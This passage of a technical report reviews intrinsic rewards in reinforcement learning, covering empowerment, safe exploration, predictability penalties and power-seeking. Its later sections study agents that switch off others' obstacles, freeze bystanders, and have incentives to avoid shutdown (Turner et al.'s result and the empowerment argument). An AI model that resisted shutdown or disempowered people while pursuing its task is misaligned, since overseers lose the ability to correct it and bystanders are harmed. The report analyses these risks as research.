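Other studies also point towards control. The journal version of the paper, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, cites an experiment by Brändle and colleagues in which adults playing an alchemy game tended to create elements that made more reactions possible. It also cites work by Melnikoff and colleagues that links empowerment with "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery.

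### Three star machines

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) separated control from variety experimentally in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They also review older studies in which a ribbon tied a baby's foot to a mobile. Three-month-olds learned to kick to move it, and infants in such experiments carried on even when they barely looked at the result. They smiled when they caused the effect, but not when it happened independently of their actions.

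In the new study, 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. The first always produced the same size of star, whichever slot was used. The second produced a size that matched the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. Yiu and colleagues call the first machine controllable but not variable. In this report's terms, it is only predictable, because the choice of slot doesn't affect the size. The machines correspond to the three rooms in the first section, and their empowerment is 0, 1.58 and 0 bits, respectively.

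When participants had to make an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the right slot on the second machine, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They also applied what they had seen to hats and light bulbs. Then they chose a machine to keep, once for work ("to make new things") and once for play.

| Machine kept | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
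| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same star every time | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Size follows the slot | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Random size | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

(Some of these shares follow from the test statistics. The text gives 66.7% for the adults who chose the random machine for work, but the statistic fits 6.67%.)

For work, both groups favoured the machine that gave them control over varied results. Anyone with a task should choose that machine, so this is weak evidence that people want control for its own sake. The question about play tests that more directly, but the children's answers to it were indistinguishable from guessing. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work, though adults still preferred control by a smaller margin. Empowerment also cannot explain why more adults kept the first machine than the third for work, since both score zero.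 They may have valued predictability itself.

A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. On one, the slot determined the star's size, and brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined brightness, and size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults picked the one that let them control size. When asked the same about making things brighter, 71% of the children and 88% of the adults picked the one that let them control brightness. Most people with a goal could therefore disregard variation they did not control, which a curious agent fails to do when it is distracted by a noisy television.

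### What this suggests for artificial agents

Yiu and colleagues conclude that an accurate causal model necessarily brings more empowerment, and that seeking empowerment makes the model more accurate. The alarm is a counterexample to both claims if one measures empowerment in the real world, as Viteri and colleagues do. Knowing that the alarm will ring gives the agent no new influence, and pressing the display's buttons teaches it nothing.

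The claim is more plausible when empowerment is estimated from the agent's own knowledge, which is closer to what Lidayan and colleagues measured. This estimate grows as the agent learns to control something, so a reward for its growth would stop once the agent had mastered a toy. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) notes that agents built to seek control often assume a fixed model of the world, so their estimates can't grow through learning. It also describes a loop in which curiosity provides the knowledge needed for new skills, and skills such as walking give the agent more to be curious about.

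The human data are correlations and choices between machines, so they cannot establish that rewarding variety first and control later would work in an artificial agent. Lidayan and colleagues did not train an agent on empowerment. The nearest test so far is Ji and colleagues' Crafter agent, which did much better when training began with an extra incentive to move far and gradually shifted to empowerment. Even a reward for growing control would not reward an agent for learning facts that it cannot use to control anything, such as whether the alarm will ring. To make an agent look for those facts, a designer has to reward information as well.

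## Safety when exploration can do harm

A simulated robot can fall off a cliff thousands of times while it learns, and researchers usually judge only its final policy. For a real robot, every fall can do damage. Safe exploration means limiting the damage an agent does while it is still learning, as well as afterwards. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define their field to include safety during learning, in the finished policy, or both. Gehring and Precup's helicopter result is relevant under this definition because the helicopter stayed in the air longer during training.

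### Older approaches

García and Fernández sorted the existing methods into those that change what the agent maximizes and those that change how it explores. Methods in the second group either give the agent outside knowledge or use a measure of risk to steer its exploration.

A common change to the objective is to add a constraint. The designer defines a cost $c_t$, such as 1 for each collision, and a limit $d$, and the agent solves

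$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

With almost no discounting, a limit of $d = 0.1$ allows the finished policy to collide once in ten episodes on average. This approach goes back at least to Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers it for single agents and for groups. But the limit applies to a policy's average cost, and an agent that has to learn the costs by trial and error may exceed it many times before finding a policy that complies.

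Risk-averse objectives subtract a penalty for spread from the expected return. Suppose one action gives 5 for certain and another gives 0 or 12 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher mean, 6, but its variance is 36. If the agent subtracts a tenth of the variance, the gamble scores 2.4 and the agent takes the certain 5.

A more direct way to avoid irreversible harm is to allow only actions after which the agent can very probably return to its previous state. This requires some knowledge of what the actions do.

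The rewards in the previous sections overlap with these approaches. TD controllability is a measure of risk that steers exploration. Empowerment resembles the requirement that the agent be able to return, because an agent usually has fewer possible futures after an irreversible step. But none of these rewards sets a limit on harm, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any danger.

### A pit with no way out

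Suppose a robot can fall into a pit where nothing changes and no action has any effect. Elsewhere it has two levers. Each lever brings up its own picture 90% of the time and the other lever's picture 10% of the time. One picture gives a task reward of 1, and the robot always pulls the lever that usually brings it up. The table compares the average intrinsic reward per step once the robot has learned everything about both places. The figures are in bits, except for TD controllability.

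| Reward | In the pit | At the levers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | 0 | 0.47 |
| Familiarity, as in SMiRL | 0 | −0.47 |
| Low transition entropy | 0 | −0.47 |
| TD controllability | 0 | −0.18 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0.53 |

The three rewards for some form of predictability all favour the pit. TD controllability does so even if the pit gives a penalty of 1 at every step. The correct value of being there is then $-1/(1-\gamma)$, and the TD error is

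$$\delta = -1 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 0.$$

Gehring and Precup's agent would still avoid the pit, because it adds controllability to a task value that includes the penalty. An agent with no task reward has no penalty to offset the pit's perfect predictability. SMiRL's robots did learn to avoid falls, but in tasks where falling led to unfamiliar states or, in some versions, ended the episode.

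Surprisal favours the levers in the long run, but it also rewards falling into the pit until the agent can predict the fall. Empowerment is the only reward in the table that gives the pit its lowest possible value without first rewarding the fall as a novelty. However, that value does not measure harm, since a robot locked in a safe charging station also has an empowerment of zero.

Empowerment also gives the agent little warning near the pit. In the earlier open-grid example, the agent could reach 13 cells in two steps, so its empowerment was 3.70 bits. If a neighbouring cell is a pit, the agent can no longer reach the cell directly behind it in two steps, but the pit still counts as an outcome. That leaves 12 outcomes, and empowerment falls only to 3.58 bits. With a one-step horizon, standing beside the pit doesn't lower empowerment. The large drop comes only after the agent has stepped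 in, so to avoid the pit, the agent has to predict the result of that step before taking it.

### Before the first accident

An agent that learns from its own errors cannot foresee an accident unlike anything it has experienced. Suppose an action drops the robot into the pit once in 1,000 tries on average and otherwise has the same harmless result. The chance of taking it 500 times without falling is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. If the robot doesn't fall in those 500 tries, all its TD errors will have shrunk towards zero. The action will then look almost perfectly safe, and the robot will get an error that corrects this impression only when it falls.

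Computing empowerment from a learned model has the same limitation. If the model was trained on data without pits, it may treat a pit cell as ordinary floor, unless the model makes the agent avoid all unfamiliar places.

Near misses can help an agent learn to avoid harm. A helicopter usually becomes unsteady before it crashes, and if the agent describes similar states by shared features, prediction errors in one unsteady state lower the scores of others. This doesn't help with dangers that have no warning signs, such as a pit hidden under snow.

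Knowledge of a first accident therefore has to come from another source, such as a designer, a simulator or an existing controller. García and Fernández, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start with robust but suboptimal behaviour and improve it step by step. They tested the method on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also starts from prior policies.

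### Curiosity and control among lava and ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* compares curiosity and empowerment in a grid world where exploring can be fatal. Lava ends the episode, and on ice the agent may slip and end up somewhere it didn't intend to go. The agent starts in a corner room whose exit is a gap between walls and lava. It can reach the larger area beyond by an icy shortcut or a longer, reliable route.

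Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu tested three intrinsic rewards, without any task reward:

- Novelty is $-\log$ of the share of all visits that went to the new state.
- Information gain is how much the agent expects the next observation to change its forecast for that state and action.
- Empowerment here looks only one step ahead.

The paper also tests the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. The agent in the main comparison kept a table of how often each action had led to each state, and always took the action with the highest estimated value. The comparison used five runs of 10,000 steps each.

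Rewarding information gain led to the most thorough exploration, but also to many deaths on the ice. The reward should fade on ice once the agent knows the odds of slipping. A single observation made the agent's model about 99% certain of the outcome on ordinary floor, but learning the odds on ice takes many attempts, and each one can end in lava.

The agent that maximized empowerment never died, because it never left its starting position. The reward probably explains why it stayed. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, and these actions have three different results on any ordinary floor cell, even in front of a wall, where moving forward changes nothing. Each known cell therefore scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. An unknown cell scores close to zero because the model initially assigns every outcome the same probability, so leaving a known cell could only lower the reward.

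With the sum of the two rewards, the agent explored most of the environment and found more states per death than with either reward alone. Information gain led it to unknown cells, and empowerment kept it off the ice, but only after it had stepped on the ice and learned that it was uncontrollable there. The number of states found per death is also a lenient measure of safety, because finding enough states can offset any number of deaths.

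A second agent, based on DreamerV3, learned a compressed description of the world from images over a million steps. When rewarded for empowerment, it explored the whole corner room but did not pass the gap. Combining the rewards helped this agent less than it had helped the tabular agent.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu then trained the Dreamer agent in four kinds of simpler grid world, each either harmful or harmless and either fixed or random. After training on intrinsic rewards, the agent had to earn a task reward in new layouts of the same kind. Novelty and information gain worked best in the fixed worlds, and empowerment worked best in the random ones. Combined rewards generally matched or beat separate ones.

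When rewarded for novelty, the agent had the least varied observations and actions of all, because its learned description of the world kept changing slightly and made familiar places count as new. When rewarded for information gain in a harmless world with randomly moving walls, it watched the walls and rarely reached the goal. This reward measured how much each image changed the agent's estimate of the current situation, so the agent gained information from every random movement, as it would from seeing each throw of a die. When rewarded for empowerment, the agent settled in open areas of the fixed worlds, far from walls and lava. In the random worlds, it had to keep moving to preserve its influence.

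### Charging for information

The predictability so far is that of the world to the agent. People who share a road or a workshop with a robot also need to predict the robot. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, get simpler behaviour by charging the agent for what it has to look up. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation $s$ into a short description $z$, and the policy sees only $z$. A model $m$ forecasts the next description. The agent receives

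$$\tilde r = r + \lambda \big[\log m(z' \mid z,a) - \log \phi(z' \mid s')\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the price per bit. During training, the algorithm adjusts this price to keep the agent within an information budget.

Suppose the description records only whether the next car is near or far, and the encoder assigns probability 1 to "near". If the model had predicted "near" with probability 1/8, encoding the observation takes 3 bits. With a predicted probability of 1/2 it takes 1 bit, and with a probability of 1 it takes none. The agent can use fewer bits by describing the world in less detail or by staying where it can predict the next description.

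The driving tests show the second kind of saving. Agents earned reward for driving fast without hitting other cars, and those with smaller information budgets overtook less often. When agents had to stay in one lane, they needed more bits within 15 metres of the car ahead, and an agent with a small budget stayed more than 30 metres behind it.

The method reached a return of 3,562 on a simulated two-legged walker limited to 0.3 bits per observation. The best alternative with the same limit, which compressed its observations with a recurrent network, reached 1,978, and two methods that compressed each observation separately reached about 530. Policies limited to fewer bits were also more robust to missing observations, a heavier robot body and a more slippery floor.

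Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent that stops observing and relies on its forecasts loses at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$ in expected return. Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest return possible, and $C$ is the information the agent would have used in an episode, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For positive rewards, the bound is uninformative once $C$ reaches 2 nats. An agent using 0.3 bits per step reaches that level in about ten steps, so the evidence for robustness in long episodes comes from the experiments.

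The main drawback is that policies that use few bits often get less reward on the task they were trained for, and Eysenbach and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove this trade-off. They also warn that the most informative states may be the hardest to compress. They suggest collecting as much information as possible during exploration and limiting bits only in the policy for the task. That would make the final behaviour simpler but leave exploration as dangerous as before.

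### Minimizing the entropy rate

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalize unpredictable movement directly. Their agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - k\,\bar h, \qquad \bar h = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(s_t \mid s_{t-1}).$$

The entropy rate $\bar h$ is the average uncertainty about the next state for an observer who knows the policy and sees the current state. It differs from the state entropy that SMiRL reduces. For example, an agent that alternates between two rooms has a state entropy of 1 bit but an entropy rate of 0. A penalty on the entropy rate therefore allows an agent to travel widely as long as it moves predictably.

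The entropy rate depends on the policy, so it is awkward to use as an ordinary reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead penalize transition entropy, $H(s' \mid s,a)$, and prove that a deterministic policy that minimizes average transition entropy also minimizes the entropy rate. The guarantee does not cover policies that choose actions at random. An agent that picks at random among four reliable levers has a transition entropy of 0, but an observer faces 2 bits of uncertainty at every step. In practice, the agent estimates the penalty from the squared error of a forward model, which makes it a prediction-error bonus with the sign reversed.

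In one test, the agent could reach its goal by crossing slippery ground near lava, where it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction, or by going around it. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, did not learn to avoid the slippery ground, while the agent with the penalty consistently went around. In a simulation of motorway driving, the penalty made agents slow down and stop overtaking. At $k = 1$, episodes lasted 29.6 steps on average, compared with 24.4 under PPO, and the total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9. The reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71 because the task rewarded speed.

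The loss in return was larger for simulated robots. The table gives the average return of ten trained agents per setting, each tested over 50 episodes without random actions. The row for $k = 0$ is ordinary PPO.

| Weight $k$ | Walker | Ant | Half-cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,145 | 3,014 | 5,192 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | 3,185 | 5,116 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | 2,634 | 5,342 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | 1,612 | 5,687 |
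| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1,218 | 4,463 |

The standard deviations are mostly above 1,000, so the small gains at $k = 0.05$ may be due to chance. At $k = 0.5$, the walker and the ant lost about 60% of their return. The ant's episodes lengthened from 808 to 986 steps, so it fell less often, but it earned only about 1.2 points per step. It probably spent much of its time standing or moving very little, a mild form of the dark-room problem.

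Jarne Ornia and colleagues also compared a version of their method built on Soft Actor-Critic with Eysenbach and colleagues' Robust Predictable Control. At $k = 1$, their method had the lower entropy rate on all three robots. It got more reward on the ant and the half-cheetah but less on a one-legged hopper (1,557, compared with 2,667 for Robust Predictable Control at the better of two information budgets). They call the comparison qualitative because Robust Predictable Control does not try to minimize the entropy rate. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) is a later paper with the same aim.

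Both groups evaluated trained policies and did not count accidents during training, so their results concern safety after learning. Jarne Ornia and colleagues even let agents train for a while before applying the penalty.

Another of their tests points to a different risk. A moving obstacle stood between the agent and its goal, and the agent could switch it off, which lowered its reward from 1 to 0.95. When penalized for unpredictability, the agent learned to switch the obstacle off every time. If the obstacle were someone else's robot, the agent would be making its own path predictable by stopping that person's work. Rhinehart and colleagues gave a similar warning about agents that seek certainty.

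### Why control is useful for most goals

An agent that seeks control has a more direct reason to interfere with others. Ji and colleagues' Crafter agent gathered materials and tools because they increased its control over its inventory. That did no harm in a single-player game, but where people need the same resources, such an agent could leave them with less.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that a tendency to keep options open can arise without any reward for control. They define the power of a state as the average return an agent could achieve from there over many possible reward functions $R$:

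$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R$ is the best possible return under $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent has no choice about being there, and the factor in front turns the sum into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between staying and moving permanently to one other state, the current state's power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such random numbers.

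The main proof uses symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left to a single final state or right to a choice of two. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the reward on the left with either one on the right makes right the best choice. If the three rewards differ, right is best in two thirds of the ways to assign them. If being switched off is one of 100 possible final states, it is optimal in only 1% of the assignments for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent to avoid shutdown.

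This result covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely. "Most" counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also give a counterexample to the idea that more power is always worth having. In a small world, one state has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but reaching the more powerful one takes a detour that is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

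Their measure can also differ from empowerment. Suppose an agent collects a reward at each of two steps and can reach two states at each step. In one world its first choice determines both states, while in the other it can choose again at the second step. Empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds, whether it is computed over one step or two, because it depends only on the last state. With random rewards between 0 and 1, however, the highest total reward the agent can collect averages 1.23 in the first world and 1.33 in the second.

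For an agent rewarded for empowerment, the argument about shutdown doesn't depend on counting reward functions. Such an agent gets no more reward from being switched off than from falling into the pit, because both leave it without any influence. Relying on empowerment to keep a robot out of lava therefore also gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Rewarding other people's control

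One proposed answer is to reward the agent for people's empowerment instead of its own. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which minimizing a human player's empowerment made an agent hostile and maximizing it made an agent helpful. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that the approach is appealing because an assistant that widens a person's choices does not need to work out what the person wants. They cite Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) for this approach, and Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) for a simpler version that counts the choices open to another agent.

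These proposals mostly involve one assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. In 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained one kind of assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Neither assistant received any reward concerning the bystander.

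The effect is measured by how much information the bystander's next three actions carried about where things ended up, added up over an episode. The bystander counts as disempowered if this total is lower with the trained assistant than with one acting at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
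| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant ended up on the bystander's goal or in a narrow passage. The 96% came from an assistant that froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise in its estimate of the user's goal. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random.

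The random assistant is a debatable baseline. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. A random assistant would probably have moved the box eventually, so leaving it counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant. Conflicts are also more likely in small, crowded grids than in an open space.

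Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant in 110 layouts on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's task reward fell significantly. The sum gave both people equal weight, and they point out that there is no correct set of weights. With several bystanders, the assistant would also have to know which actions each of them could take.
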